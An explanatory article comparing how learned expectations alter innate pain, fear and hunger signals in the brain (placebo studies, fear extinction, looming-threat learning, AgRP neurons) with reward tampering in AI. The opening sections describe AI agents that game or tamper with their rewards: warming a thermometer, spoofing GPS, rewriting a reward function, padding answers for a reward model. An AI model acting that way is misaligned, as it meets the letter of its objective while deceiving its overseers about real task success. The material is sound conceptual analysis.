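# Top-Down Control of Innate Signals in the Brain and AI Influence over Its Own Reward Inputs

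## What is being compared?

In neuroscience, top-down control is the influence of learned expectations on more basic signals, such as those for pain, fear and hunger. In artificial intelligence (AI), reward tampering occurs when a learning system raises its own score by interfering with the process that produces the score. Both involve a part that learns, a simpler part that does not, and a way for the learning part to change what the simpler part receives.

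One example from each side shows the similarity. In *Placebo treatment affects brain systems related to affective and cognitive processes*, Botvinik-Nezer, Petre and colleagues (2024) put the same inert cream on two patches of skin in nearly 400 people. They described it as an effective painkiller on one patch and as a control with no effect on the other. In a training phase, they secretly applied milder heat to the "painkiller" patch so that the cream seemed to work. Then they tested both patches at the same temperatures. On a scale from 0 (no pain) to 1 (the worst imaginable), people rated the heat at 0.129 on average where they believed they had the painkiller and at 0.183 where they did not.

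Designers might reward a household robot for keeping a room warm, based on the reading from a thermometer on the wall. The robot could turn on the heating or hold a hot cup against the thermometer, and it would get the same reward either way.

### Reinforcement learning in outline

The robot's predicament belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. The standard textbook is Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The learner is the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. At each time step the agent receives some representation of the environment's state and chooses an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is a single number, and finds itself in a new state. Its aim is to maximise the total reward over time, or return:

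G<sub>t</sub> = R<sub>t+1</sub> + R<sub>t+2</sub> + … + R<sub>T</sub>

where T is the final step. Outside textbooks an agent seldom has access to the full state. It gets an observation, such as a camera image or a battery reading, and has to infer the rest.

One of the textbook's examples is an office robot that collects empty soda cans. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back to its charger. It gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs out and someone has to rescue it. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low". The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there on. A fully charged robot in an empty corridor gets no reward at that moment, but its state has a high value because it will probably find cans later.

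Learning runs on the gap between what the agent expected and what it got. In its simplest form this reward prediction error is

δ = R<sub>t+1</sub> + V(S<sub>t+1</sub>) − V(S<sub>t</sub>)

where V is the agent's current estimate of value. Suppose the robot expects five more cans, finds one, and now expects another six. The error is 1 + 6 − 5 = 2. Things went better than forecast, so the agent raises its estimate for the earlier state and becomes more likely to repeat what it did there. An error of zero teaches it nothing. The same quantity is a large part of why anyone applies this vocabulary to brains: the activity of some neurons that release dopamine closely parallels reward prediction errors, as the researcher Adam Marblestone recounts in an essay for the magazine Asterisk.

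Some agents also have a learned world model, which represents and predicts the agent's surroundings, its body and itself. With a world model, the robot can work out what an action would lead to before trying it, including what a hot cup would do to a thermometer.

### From the world to the reward

The path from the state of the world to a change in behaviour has several links:

world or body → sensor → reward input → fixed reward rule → reward → learning

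In the robot's case, a thermometer measures the room's temperature, and its reading is the reward input. The fixed reward rule is a line of code that a programmer wrote, perhaps "1 if the reading is above 20 degrees, otherwise 0", and it does not change with learning. Its output is the reward, which drives changes in the robot's policy and value estimates. In an animal, the chain might start with scalded skin or an empty stomach, and innate circuitry serves as the rule. A reward input can come straight from a sensor, or it can be a learned estimate, such as the robot's best guess at the temperature of a room that has no thermometer.

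In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto place the boundary between agent and environment inside the body of the robot or animal. They treat a robot's sensors and motors as part of the environment, along with an animal's muscles and skeleton. They also place the reward calculation in the environment, even though it physically happens inside the robot or animal, because it defines the agent's task and so must be beyond the agent's "ability to change arbitrarily".

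That is a convention for setting up a problem, and it need not hold in a real machine. *REALab* (2020), a paper on a simulation platform for studying tampering, points out that standard simulations assume a feedback signal the agent cannot influence, whereas real feedback can drift from the truth because hardware fails or because the agent manipulates its supervisor. The mathematics still applies when this happens. A robot that warms the thermometer is solving the problem its designers wrote down, perhaps optimally, but it isn't doing what they wanted.

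### Kinds of tampering

Interference can occur at almost any link, and its usual name depends on which one. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "reward process" for the reward function, the machinery that gathers data for it, and any means by which users update it. It defines reward tampering as the agent's inappropriate influence on that process.

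Reward-function tampering changes the rule itself. In their hypothetical example, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer designs its own update, which replaces its reward function with one that always gives the maximum reward. They also include a real case, a 1954 experiment in which rats could press a button to stimulate their own brains through an electrode, and did so even when it meant going without food and sleep. This case fits a little loosely, because the rats left the rule unchanged and drove its output directly. Many writers call this wireheading, meaning that an agent gets reward by controlling the reward channel instead of achieving what the reward was meant to encourage.

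An agent that tampers with its reward inputs leaves the reward rule intact but changes the inputs so that they no longer match the state they are supposed to measure. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its satellite-navigation receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. Under their definition, an agent tampers when it pushes the relationship between its observations and the task-relevant features of the world outside the intended range. A robot that turns its head changes what its camera shows, but this doesn't count as tampering because designers expect it.

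Sensor manipulation is reward-input tampering that targets a measuring device or what reaches it. The car exploits a fault in the device. If a robot props a photograph of a tidy room in front of its camera, the camera still accurately shows what is in front of it, but the image no longer depends on whether the room is tidy. An agent could also tamper with a reward input without manipulating a sensor. For example, if its reward depended on its own estimate of the temperature, it might find a way to raise that estimate directly.

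In reward-model exploitation, an agent takes advantage of errors in the reward rule without changing the rule or its input. Designers often cannot write down what they want, so they train a second program, a reward model, to predict which outputs people will approve of. The agent then finds outputs that the model scores highly but the designers would not want. For example, if a reward model has learned to score long answers highly because human raters tend to like them, a chatbot can get more reward by padding its answers.

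Reward-model exploitation is a case of specification gaming, which DeepMind (2020) defines as behaviour that meets the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In a much-cited example, a program trained on a boat-racing game learned to drive in circles collecting bonuses instead of finishing the race. The AI company Anthropic treats gaming and tampering as separate but possibly connected, and has studied whether gaming, the milder behaviour, can lead to tampering. The line between the two is not perfectly clear. Everitt and colleagues exclude gaming from reward tampering in one passage but describe input tampering as a kind of gaming in another. The useful test is whether the agent has altered the reward process or only exploited an existing weakness in it.

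### Two subsystems in the brain

To ask whether a brain does anything of this sort, we need to know roughly which parts of it correspond to the learner and which to the rule. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, proposes dividing the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, cerebellum and amygdala. *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* argues that these regions start life producing signals of no use to the animal and become useful only through learning. The genome still specifies their learning algorithms and large-scale wiring, so the proposal differs from the old idea of the blank slate. The Steering Subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It is mostly innate, works from birth, and supplies the reward signals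 and built-in reactions.

The division makes it hard for evolution to connect innate rewards to learned concepts. Marblestone gives the example of feeling ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist one admires. Suppose this shame involves an innate negative reward. No innate circuit contains the concept "scientist". The cortex learns it over years, but the neurons that represent it differ from person to person, so the genome cannot specify a connection from those neurons to a circuit for shame.

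The same reasoning explains why the Steering Subsystem needs its own sensory pathways. An expanding dark shape overhead often means that a bird of prey is coming, and mice run from it without having to learn to. The visual cortex could not reliably trigger this response, because nothing guarantees in advance which of its cells, if any, will come to detect such shapes. The superior colliculus, an older and mostly innate visual structure in the midbrain, triggers it instead. Taste also has two processing areas, one in the cortex and one in the brainstem.

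That mechanism can handle dark shapes and sweet tastes, but not learned concepts such as an admired scientist. For these, Byrnes proposes a set of predictors, perhaps hundreds or thousands, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each one learns to predict a particular signal from the Steering Subsystem. The predictor for the sweet-taste signal, for example, receives input from a large number of neurons in the cortex. Whenever the signal arrives, the connections that helped predict it get stronger, and eventually just thinking about eating candy activates the predictor. The genome fixes the meaning of the predictor's output pathway in advance, roughly as "sweet taste coming", so an innate circuit can use the output without any concept of candy. If no sweet taste follows, the actual signal overrides the prediction and retrains the predictor (a ground-truth correction).

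### A boundary with traffic in both directions

This arrangement lets innate circuits respond to learned ideas. But the output of the learned predictors is itself a reward input, so the brain does not divide simply into one part that gives rewards and another that only receives them. In young songbirds, even the standard that determines the reward is learned. They memorise an older bird's song and then practise, and their dopamine neurons respond according to whether a note came out closer to the memorised song or further from it. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026), which adopts Byrnes's division, also describes the two subsystems as interacting in both directions.

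One reader challenged Byrnes on this, asking whether curiosity might come from the way the cortex is organised rather than from the hypothalamus or brainstem. Byrnes agrees that signals from the learning regions enter the calculation of reward prediction error. But some circuit has to determine whether each signal raises or lowers the reward, and by how much, and that circuit can still be innate. He concedes that the choice of which subsystem to assign the connection to is a little arbitrary, but in the examples he has looked at, it made more sense to count it with the brainstem and hypothalamus.

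The reply supports the idea of a fixed rule, but the output of a fixed rule can still depend on its inputs. A tax formula can stay the same for decades while the amount each person pays depends on what they write on the form. Byrnes accepts that when the Steering Subsystem defers to a predictor's guess about how good a thought is, essentially all the information in the signal comes from the learning side.

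The division itself is a contested hypothesis. Byrnes says neuroscientists seldom ask which parts of the brain learn from scratch. He expects modellers such as Randall O'Reilly to agree with the hypothesis, along with the writer and brain theorist Jeff Hawkins. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker and the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum hold that the cortex comes with specialised innate content, so he expects them to disagree strongly. Others think of the cortex as "pretrained" by evolution. Animals that have never seen anything still have cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges at particular angles. These cells look like innate content, but they could also come from a learning algorithm training on the waves of spontaneous activity that the retina produces before the eyes open. Blocking those waves does disrupt the cortex badly.

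Chen and Macosko offer a different kind of evidence, from recent atlases of the mouse brain. The atlases found the greatest variety of neuron types deep in the brain, in regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, while the cortex and cerebellum repeat a much smaller set of types. We would expect this if the deep regions hold many special-purpose innate circuits and the others run a few general learning algorithms at scale. It is weaker evidence that the cortex holds no innate knowledge, because that knowledge could lie in the wiring instead of the cell types. Chen and Macosko's support is also not independent, since they credit Byrnes with inspiring the subsystem concept and thank him for help with the writing. They add that the steering regions also change with puberty, body fat and social rank, so "fixed" has to mean only that the rule does not learn the way the cortex does. Marblestone,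 who is sympathetic to the theory, calls it "far from validated in its details".

Even if the division is only roughly right, it lets us ask how alike the brain and AI cases are. The inert cream lowered people's pain ratings, but Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues found no drop in the brain activity that best tracks incoming pain signals, so the expectation may have acted at a later point than the robot's hot cup does. The division also lets us ask when this kind of influence is dangerous and when it is useful. A reward rule can respond to a colleague's opinion or a memorised song only if it uses some of what its owner has learned, but it would be easy to fool if it accepted whatever the learned part supplied.

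## At what stage do placebo and extinction act on pain and fear?

An inert cream could lower someone's pain rating in at least four ways. Less of the signal from the heated skin might reach the brain. An innate relay along the way might respond less to the same signal. The signal might arrive at full strength but matter less because the brain judges it less threatening. Or the person might feel the same pain as without the cream but choose a lower number to please the experimenter.

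A placebo that changed the incoming pain signal would be the closest match to the robot that holds a hot cup to its thermometer, because the robot also changes its incoming signal. If a placebo changed only what people say, it would not be relevant to reward inputs. Similarly, when a mouse stops freezing at a sound or fleeing from a shadow, the incoming signal could have changed or only the response, though here researchers measure behaviour instead of collecting ratings.

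### The route down to the spinal cord

Researchers distinguish pain, which is an experience, from nociception, the nervous system's detection of stimuli strong enough to damage tissue. The two don't always correspond. In *The Perception and Endogenous Modulation of Pain*, Ossipov (2012) saw no evidence that the strength of pain directly tracks how strongly the detecting nerve fibres fire. Those fibres run from the skin to the dorsal horn, at the back of the spinal cord, where they pass the signal to neurons that lead up to the thalamus, the brain's main relay for sensation. From there the signal spreads to the cortex. Some cortical areas register the stimulus's location and strength, while others, such as the insula and the cingulate cortex, have more to do with how much it bothers us.

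Signals also travel down from the brain. The prefrontal and anterior cingulate cortex connect to the periaqueductal gray, a column of cells in the midbrain. The periaqueductal gray connects to the rostral ventromedial medulla, in the lower brainstem, whose neurons extend to the dorsal horn of the spinal cord. As Ossipov explains, this descending system can inhibit or promote further pain signals. A learned expectation could therefore act through this physical route to weaken a pain signal before it reaches the brain.

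Zamfira, Fassina and colleagues (2026), in *Placebo and nocebo effects on pain*, place this pathway inside a theory called predictive processing. On this theory, the brain estimates how much something hurts by combining what it expected with what the nerves deliver, and gives more weight to whichever it treats as more precise. In the simplest version the estimate is a weighted average:

pain = (w<sub>e</sub> × expected + w<sub>s</sub> × sensed) / (w<sub>e</sub> + w<sub>s</sub>)

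Suppose someone expects pain of 2 out of 10 and the nerves signal a 6. Averaging the two with equal weights gives a felt pain of 4. If the expectation has three times the weight, the result is 3. A confident expectation gets more weight, so it should relieve more pain than a vague one. But the formula is the same whether the averaging happens in the spinal cord or in the cortex, so it can't show at which stage placebo acts.

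*The Biology of Placebo and Nocebo Effects on Experimental and Chronic Pain* (Rossettini, Campaci and colleagues, 2023) describes studies in which volunteers received morphine several times and then, without knowing it, an inert substance. The inert substance still relieved pain, but not if the volunteers also received naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors. When the original painkiller was ketorolac, which is not an opioid, rimonabant blocked the placebo relief instead. Rimonabant acts on the CB1 receptor, which responds to the body's own cannabis-like chemicals (endocannabinoids).

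These results count against the idea that placebos change only what people report, since there is no obvious reason why blocking opioid receptors would make people less likely to report relief just to please experimenters. Naloxone blocks the relief even when people know that the treatment is inert. But opioids act at many levels, from the prefrontal cortex to the brainstem, and naloxone spreads through the whole body, so these experiments can't show which levels matter.

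### Interrupting the pathway in rats and mice

In animals, researchers can switch off one connection and see whether the relief disappears. *Opioidergic activation of the descending pain inhibitory system underlies placebo analgesia* (Neyama, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test in rats with a nerve injury that left one hind paw oversensitive for weeks. The rats got a daily injection of the painkiller gabapentin for four days. On the fifth day, an injection of salt water alone relieved their pain, so they tolerated more pressure on the paw before pulling it away.

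The team had earlier given some rats an engineered receptor in the neurons that run from the medial prefrontal cortex to the periaqueductal gray, so that a drug could inhibit those neurons. On the test day, these rats were injected with the drug instead of salt water. The injection therefore served as the placebo and also inhibited the neurons, and the rats lost most of the relief. Rats that carried a control gene without the receptor still had relief.

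The study also traced how opioids activate the pathway. Many of the prefrontal cells that carry opioid receptors inhibit the neurons that project to the periaqueductal gray. When the brain's own opioids quiet these inhibitory cells, the projecting neurons become more active and switch on the descending system. Artificially activating the inhibitory cells also abolished the placebo relief.

Turning the pathway off made uninjured rats more sensitive to pain, so it might increase pain whatever the animal expects. But it made no difference in injured rats that had not gone through conditioning, which suggests that the test-day result reflects a loss of placebo relief and not just added pain. However, those rats' paws were already oversensitive and may have had little room to get worse. Paw withdrawal is also a simpler response than a pain rating, and rats have no reason to give the response an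 experimenter wants. But a change in withdrawal doesn't show where below the prefrontal cortex the pain signal weakened.

Chen, Niehaus and colleagues (2024), in *Neural circuit basis of placebo pain relief*, found a different route in mice. They used two connected chambers, whose floors were both pleasantly warm (30 °C) for the first three days. For the next three days, the starting chamber's floor was painfully hot (48 °C), and the mice learned to cross to the other chamber for relief. On the seventh day, both floors were at 48 °C. The ten conditioned mice still preferred the second chamber, and after crossing into it they took longer than nine control mice to lick their paws, rear up or jump. The relief lasted about 45 seconds. Naloxone abolished it when given on the test day but not when given during conditioning, so the relief depended on opioids, but learning to expect it did not.

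The neurons that became more active as the mice crossed ran from the front of the cingulate cortex to the pontine nucleus, a part of the brainstem that passes signals from the cortex to the cerebellum. This connection had no established role in pain. When Chen and colleagues inhibited it, the placebo relief weakened and the mice became more sensitive to pain. When they activated it, mice that had never been conditioned showed pain relief. The pathway can therefore produce relief by itself, but it leads towards the cerebellum and not obviously towards the spinal cord. When the researchers shut conditioned mice into one chamber or the other, it made no difference which one they were in, so the relief may have depended on making the crossing.

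Neither experiment shows that people use the same circuits. The best human evidence on the midbrain comes from Crawford, Meylakh and colleagues (2023), in *Stimulus-independent and stimulus-dependent neural networks underpin placebo analgesia responsiveness in humans*. They put two creams on the arms of 47 people, describing one as an anaesthetic and the other as a control, and scanned them at 7 tesla, which is strong enough to distinguish parts of the periaqueductal gray. Only 23 people got significant relief. Their pain ratings fell from 45 to 33 on a 100-point scale, while those of the other 24 rose from 42 to 46.

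Both groups had expected about the same amount of relief, so expecting relief was not enough to produce it. The groups differed in the activity of the lateral part of the periaqueductal gray and in its coordination with the cingulate cortex and the hypothalamus. Neyama and colleagues had targeted the neighbouring ventrolateral part, which researchers associate with opioid pain relief. The lateral part produces relief without opioids, so the two results don't fully agree. Since Crawford and colleagues sorted people by how much relief they reported, their scans link these brain differences to relief but don't establish that they cause it.

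### What human scans find

If the descending pathway works as its anatomy suggests, placebo should weaken activity in the dorsal horn. In 2009 Falk Eippert and colleagues scanned the human spinal cord during painful heat and reported this weakening. There is similar evidence for nocebo, the opposite effect, in which people feel more pain because they expect it. The 2021 review *How Negative Experience Influences the Brain* describes an experiment with a sham cream that supposedly contained capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn. Activity rose in the dorsal horn on the stimulated side, largely in the same spot that responded to the heat.

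These results come from a few small experiments that used a difficult method. The 2023 review *Harnessing the power of endogenous pain control mechanisms for novel therapeutics* explains that the spinal cord is thin, the surrounding tissue distorts the scanner's magnetic field, and every heartbeat and breath adds noise. Brain studies with much larger samples suggest a smaller effect on incoming signals.

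Zunhammer, Spisák and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of neural systems underlying placebo analgesia from individual participant fMRI data*, pooled the brain scans of 603 healthy people from 20 studies. Painful stimulation had large effects on brain activity (above 0.8 standard deviations, measured between people). Placebo treatment reduced that activity in many areas, including the insula, but by less than 0.2 standard deviations in any of them. Activity also tended to fall in the part of the thalamus where the main pain pathway from the spinal cord arrives, but this result is only suggestive because the team didn't correct it for the number of regions they examined. The scans reached no lower than the middle of the brainstem, so they can't directly confirm or refute a change in the spinal cord.

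A sharper test uses the Neurologic Pain Signature, a weighted pattern of activity across many brain regions. It tracks the strength of a painful stimulus and does not respond to several kinds of unpleasant experience that involve no bodily pain. Zunhammer's team had applied it to the same 603 people in an earlier paper. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues later used it in a study of 392 people, along with a second signature meant to capture how the brain evaluates pain. The second signature predicts the part of people's pain ratings that stimulus strength and the first signature don't explain. The cream's training phase had used only heat, so they also pressed on people's fingers to see whether the placebo effect would carry over.

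| Experiment | People | Drop in ratings | Drop in incoming-pain signature | Drop in evaluative signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pooled studies (Zunhammer and colleagues) | 603 | 0.66 | 0.08 | – |
| Heat (Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues) | 392 | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Pressure (Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues) | 392 | 0.34 | −0.02 | 0.15 |

Effects are in standard deviations, and a negative number means a slight rise. For heat, a statistical comparison favoured "no effect" on the incoming-pain signature by 23 to 1.

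The signature was sensitive enough to detect a small change in temperature, so general insensitivity doesn't explain why it hardly changed with the placebo cream. The study used three levels of heat, from 46.5 to 47.5 °C. Going from the lowest to the highest raised the average pain rating by 0.062 on the 0-to-1 scale. The cream lowered it by 0.054, nearly as much as lowering the temperature by one degree would. The signature rose clearly with the one-degree increase, so it should also have fallen if the spinal cord had blocked enough of the signal to account for the relief.

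In the pressure test, people reported less pain under the placebo, but activity rose in six of the seven brain regions that the researchers had chosen for their links to incoming pain signals. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues suggest that the increases may have reflected surprise, since the pressure hurt more than the brain had predicted. Alternatively, feeling threatened may suppress pain signals, and the cream may have reduced that suppression by making people feel safer. Nobody had reported such increases before, and both explanations were proposed after the result.

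Zunhammer and colleagues think that changes in nociception are an important part of placebo relief, though unlikely to be the whole explanation. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues conclude that low-level changes do not drive it, at least for the average person in an experiment. The two results are still compatible, because the newer study, by Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues, had a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 but could easily have missed one of 0.08. The two papers also share an author, the neuroscientist Tor Wager.

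Whether some people do block the incoming signal remains unclear. In both datasets, people who reported more relief also showed larger drops in activity in pain-related regions. This could mean strong responders use the descending pathway and others don't. But Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues point out that the patch of skin under the "painkiller" may just happen to be less sensitive, in which case the person will report less pain there and the brain will respond less, with or without a placebo effect. These differences in sensitivity cancel out in the group average but still affect comparisons between individuals.

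### Does a reward input change, or a later evaluation?

On this evidence, most of the ordinary laboratory placebo effect occurs at the stage of evaluation. The descending pathway exists, and animals appear to use it, but it seems to contribute little on average in human experiments with mild pain and a placebo cream. Stronger conditioning, such as four days of a real painkiller, might engage it more, and so might chronic pain. These experiments on healthy volunteers can't rule that out.

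A placebo can act late in pain processing without merely changing what people say. The placebo cream lowered the evaluative signature, and the drop did not depend on how effective people expected the cream to be, so a simple wish to please is less likely to explain it. However, the drop was small, and this signature is less well tested than the other and may respond to thoughts and feelings that are not specific to pain.

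Whether a late change counts as a change in a reward input depends on which signals the brain uses to compute reward. If innate circuits compute the badness of pain from signals arriving at the brainstem, then the placebo leaves the reward input mostly unchanged and alters later processing. If they also use an estimate that the cortex has already adjusted, as Byrnes's proposal allows, then that estimate is also a reward input, and the placebo has changed it. Brain signatures can't distinguish these cases because they predict how much pain people report, not how much people learn from it.

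A better test would be whether people learn less from a painful event when a placebo has dulled it. Someone who burns a finger after applying a placebo cream might feel less pain and still become just as wary of the stove. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues leave open whether the evaluative changes they found are passing biases or have lasting effects on decisions and behaviour. Lasting effects would matter more if the relief an expectation causes then counts as evidence for it.

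### Extinction adds a second memory

Fear makes learning easier to study, because researchers can create the expectation from scratch. A rat that hears a tone just before each shock to its feet soon freezes at the tone alone. If the tone then sounds many times without a shock, the freezing fades. This is called extinction, and it underlies exposure therapy for phobias.

The original fear memory survives extinction. After about three weeks, the animal may start freezing at the tone again without further shocks. The fear can also return if the tone sounds outside the place where extinction took place. Neither would happen if extinction had erased the link between tone and shock. The usual explanation is that the animal forms a second memory, roughly "this tone is harmless here", which inhibits the first. The second memory is more closely tied to its time and place than the first, so a change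 in either can bring back the old fear.

The formula for reward prediction error gives the error signal that drives this learning. Suppose the tone has come to predict an outcome worth −1. If the tone sounds, no shock follows, and the animal expects nothing further, the error is 0 + 0 − (−1) = +1, which means that things went better than expected. The absence of a shock provides the ground truth that corrects the animal's prediction. Ximena Salinas-Hernández and colleagues reported in 2018 that some dopamine neurons in mice respond when an expected shock fails to arrive, and that silencing them at that moment impaired extinction.

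In the standard account, the memory linking tone and shock depends on the amygdala, which triggers freezing through its connections to the hypothalamus and brainstem. During extinction, part of the medial prefrontal cortex comes to excite inhibitory cells in the amygdala, which reduce its output. The hippocampus supplies information about where the animal is, which would explain why extinction often fails to carry over to a new place.

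Ordinary extinction changes a rat's response to the tone but not to the shock. A rat that has completely stopped freezing at the tone still jumps when it gets a shock, and one or two new pairings of tone and shock can make the tone frightening again. In the terms of Byrnes's model, a learned predictor that provides input to the innate circuit no longer predicts a shock when the tone plays, but the circuit still responds to its inputs by the same rule.

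### Unlearning an instinct

Mice fear a dark shape expanding overhead without any training, so there is no learned trigger to remove. *Overwriting an instinct* (Mederos, Blakely and colleagues, 2025) showed that mice can still learn to ignore the shape, and identified in unusual detail where in the brain this change happens.

The pathway for this escape runs from the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, to the periaqueductal gray, and it works without the cortex. Mice that can run to a shelter often keep doing so for days, perhaps because they never stay to find out that the shadow is harmless. So the researchers blocked the way to the shelter with a barrier and showed the mice a series of shadows, faint at first and then darker. When they removed the barrier and showed the darkest shadow, the mice rarely fled.

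They then silenced a group of visual areas beyond the primary visual cortex at different times:

- In mice that had never seen the shadow, silencing these areas made no difference, and the animals fled as usual.
- In mice that were going through the training, it prevented learning, and they went on fleeing afterwards.
- In mice that had already learned, it again made no difference, and they stayed put.

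The cortex was therefore necessary for acquiring the lesson and not for applying it. Something further down must have stored it.

The team looked for the storage site by following the cortex's outgoing connections. Silencing the direct connection to the superior colliculus during training had no effect on learning, even though the colliculus would be the obvious place to interfere with an escape. Silencing the connection to the ventrolateral geniculate nucleus (vLGN), a small and mostly inhibitory region that also receives signals directly from the eye, did prevent learning. Silencing the primary visual cortex's input to the vLGN had no effect, so the signals needed for learning had to come from the higher visual areas.

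Fratzl, Koltchev and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible inhibitory control of visually evoked defensive behavior*, found that stimulating the vLGN abolished escape and that suppressing it made mice flee more readily. When Mederos and colleagues later silenced the vLGN in trained mice, the animals started fleeing again, and stopped as soon as the silencing ended. This could mean that the vLGN stores what the mice learned, but given the earlier findings, it could also mean that the vLGN suppresses escape regardless of learning.

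To separate these, they targeted only the vLGN cells that receive input from the higher visual areas. Activating them in six untrained mice suppressed escape, as though the animals had already learned. Destroying them before training impaired learning, but destroying the more numerous cells that receive input from the primary visual cortex did not. In recordings from nine mice, 29 per cent of the cells that responded to the shadow came to respond more strongly during learning, 58 per cent didn't change and 13 per cent responded less. Most of the cells that the higher visual areas excite were among those whose responses grew, and after learning the shadow evoked this stronger response even when the researchers cut off the cortical input.

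The lasting change seems to be in the connections from inhibitory neurons to these vLGN cells. Before training, this inhibition keeps the cells' brake on escape weak. During training, the vLGN cells release endocannabinoids, which travel backwards across the synapse and make the inhibitory neurons less likely to release their transmitter. In brain slices from trained mice, inhibitory signals reached the vLGN cells less often, but each signal was as strong as before. Drugs that blocked either endocannabinoid production or the endocannabinoid receptor in the vLGN prevented learning but did not change fear in untrained mice. A drug that activated the receptor there caused a long-lasting loss of escape without training.

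Ordinary extinction needs some of the same chemistry. The 2025 review *Understanding the Role of Endocannabinoids in Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* reports that mice without the CB1 receptor learn and retain extinction poorly. The looming case differs in where the learning occurs. The Transmitter's *Subthalamic plasticity helps mice squelch innate fear responses* reports that researchers usually associate fear memory with the hippocampus, amygdala, cerebellum and prefrontal cortex, all of which Byrnes would count as learning regions or parts of them. In the looming case, input from the cortex instead changes an inhibitory relay next to the innate escape circuit.

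It is less clear what the cortex signals during this learning. It might signal that the shadow led to nothing bad, or only that this is a familiar shadow in a familiar place. Mederos and colleagues think that cortical input and direct input from the eye have to arrive together to trigger the change, but they didn't identify what the cortical input signals. They measured escape, not reward, so the experiment shows that learning can alter an innate reaction, but not whether the shadow became less unpleasant. Whether such a change should count as tampering is a separate question.

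The result also differs from placebo relief in how long the cortex has to stay involved. Neyama and colleagues removed the relief by quieting a prefrontal pathway on the day of the test, after the rats had finished learning. Placebo relief, at least in those rats, therefore needs the learned part of the brain to keep acting on the innate part. The trained mice no longer needed the visual cortex to ignore the shadow, since quieting it after they had learned had no effect.

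### How permanent is the change?

Learning that an innate threat is harmless might be harder to lose than ordinary extinction if it is stored close to the innate circuit. Conway, Autore and colleagues (2025), in *Extinction and subsequent updating of innate fear responses*, tested this by repeatedly showing mice the looming shape over six days, without a barrier and without any harm. The mice stopped freezing and running for shelter. They were still much less fearful three weeks later, and just as calm in an unfamiliar place. Extinguished fear of a tone tends to return with time and in new places.

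The mice could still become afraid again. After one day of seeing the shadow paired with a shock, they froze when they next saw it, though they did not go back to running for shelter. Neither a shock alone nor a shock paired with a dimming disc, which had never frightened them, had this effect, so something about the shadow's original meaning still made it easier to fear.

When the freezing came back, it depended on a group of cells in the hippocampus. These cells had been active when the mice first saw the shadow, but the mice had not needed them to be afraid of it then. Recordings showed that the old instinct had not returned. Activity in the superior colliculus and the periaqueductal gray had surged when the mice first saw the shadow and had faded over the six days. It stayed low after the freezing came back, apart from a possible slight recovery in the colliculus in the first few seconds.

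The colliculus results would make sense if the vLGN were still providing inhibition, but Conway and colleagues used a different training method and did not test this. The vLGN is probably not the only site involved. *Interpeduncular GABAergic neuron function controls threat processing and innate defensive adaptive learning* (Molas, Williams and colleagues, 2024) links the same kind of learning to the interpeduncular nucleus, a small region in the midbrain. Learned changes to instincts can also involve senses other than vision. *The Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Learned Modulation of Innate Olfactory Behavior* (2024) reports that thirsty mice can learn to tolerate a predator's odour when it comes with water, and that they need part of the frontal cortex to do so.

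## How do expectations of food change hunger signals?

Much of the hunger signal comes from a small group of cells in the hypothalamus, which is part of Byrnes's Steering Subsystem. Researchers can therefore record this signal directly, whereas the placebo studies had to infer from ratings, scans and paw movements whether an expectation had changed an innate signal. In 2015, three teams recorded these hypothalamic cells in awake mice and found that they became less active when a hungry mouse noticed food, before it had eaten any.

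### The hunger neurons

The cells, called AgRP neurons, are in the arcuate nucleus, near the bottom of the hypothalamus. They are named after agouti-related protein, an appetite-stimulating substance they release. As Byrnes describes, ghrelin from an empty stomach excites them, while peptide YY from a full gut and leptin from fat cells inhibit them. The neurons connect to circuits for motivation, pain tolerance and body heat, so a starving animal can put food first and save energy.

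Artificially activating AgRP neurons makes a full mouse eat voraciously, and silencing or destroying them can make mice stop eating altogether. But mice don't always stop, according to *AgRP neuron activity enhances reward-related consummatory behaviors during energy deficit in mice* (2025). *Palatability Can Drive Feeding Independent of AgRP Neurons* (Denis, Joly-Amado et al., 2015) found that mice can eat without these neurons when the food is tasty enough, so the neurons are not the only drive to eat.

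Before 2015, most researchers thought AgRP neurons tracked the body's energy supply. They believed that hormones in the blood slowly raised the neurons' activity during a fast and slowly lowered it during a meal.

### A fall before the first bite

Zachary Knight's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, expected to see that slow decline. In *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits* (2015), Chen, Lin and colleagues gave the AgRP neurons of mice a protein that glows more brightly when the cells are active, and measured the glow through an optical fibre. Ten mice fasted overnight and then got a pellet of chow, their ordinary food. Five minutes later the glow had fallen by 37 per cent. About 63 per cent of that fall happened within 20 seconds (the time constant). On average, 96 per cent of the fall happened before the first bite.

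A rubber stopper of about the same size had little effect on hungry mice, and chow had little effect on mice that had not fasted. Peanut butter reduced activity by 54 per cent in hungry mice, more than chow did, and by 24 per cent even in fed mice. When the mice could see and smell peanut butter but not reach it, activity fell by 39 per cent within two minutes. When they could only smell it, activity fell by 12 per cent and recovered within eight minutes.

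The team also injected mice with ghrelin, which raised the activity by 71 per cent. Without food, activity stayed high for the whole recording. A pellet of chow reversed much of the rise within seconds, far too quickly for digestion to contribute. When the researchers took chow away from fasted mice after two minutes, activity rose again, but more than ten times as slowly as it had fallen.

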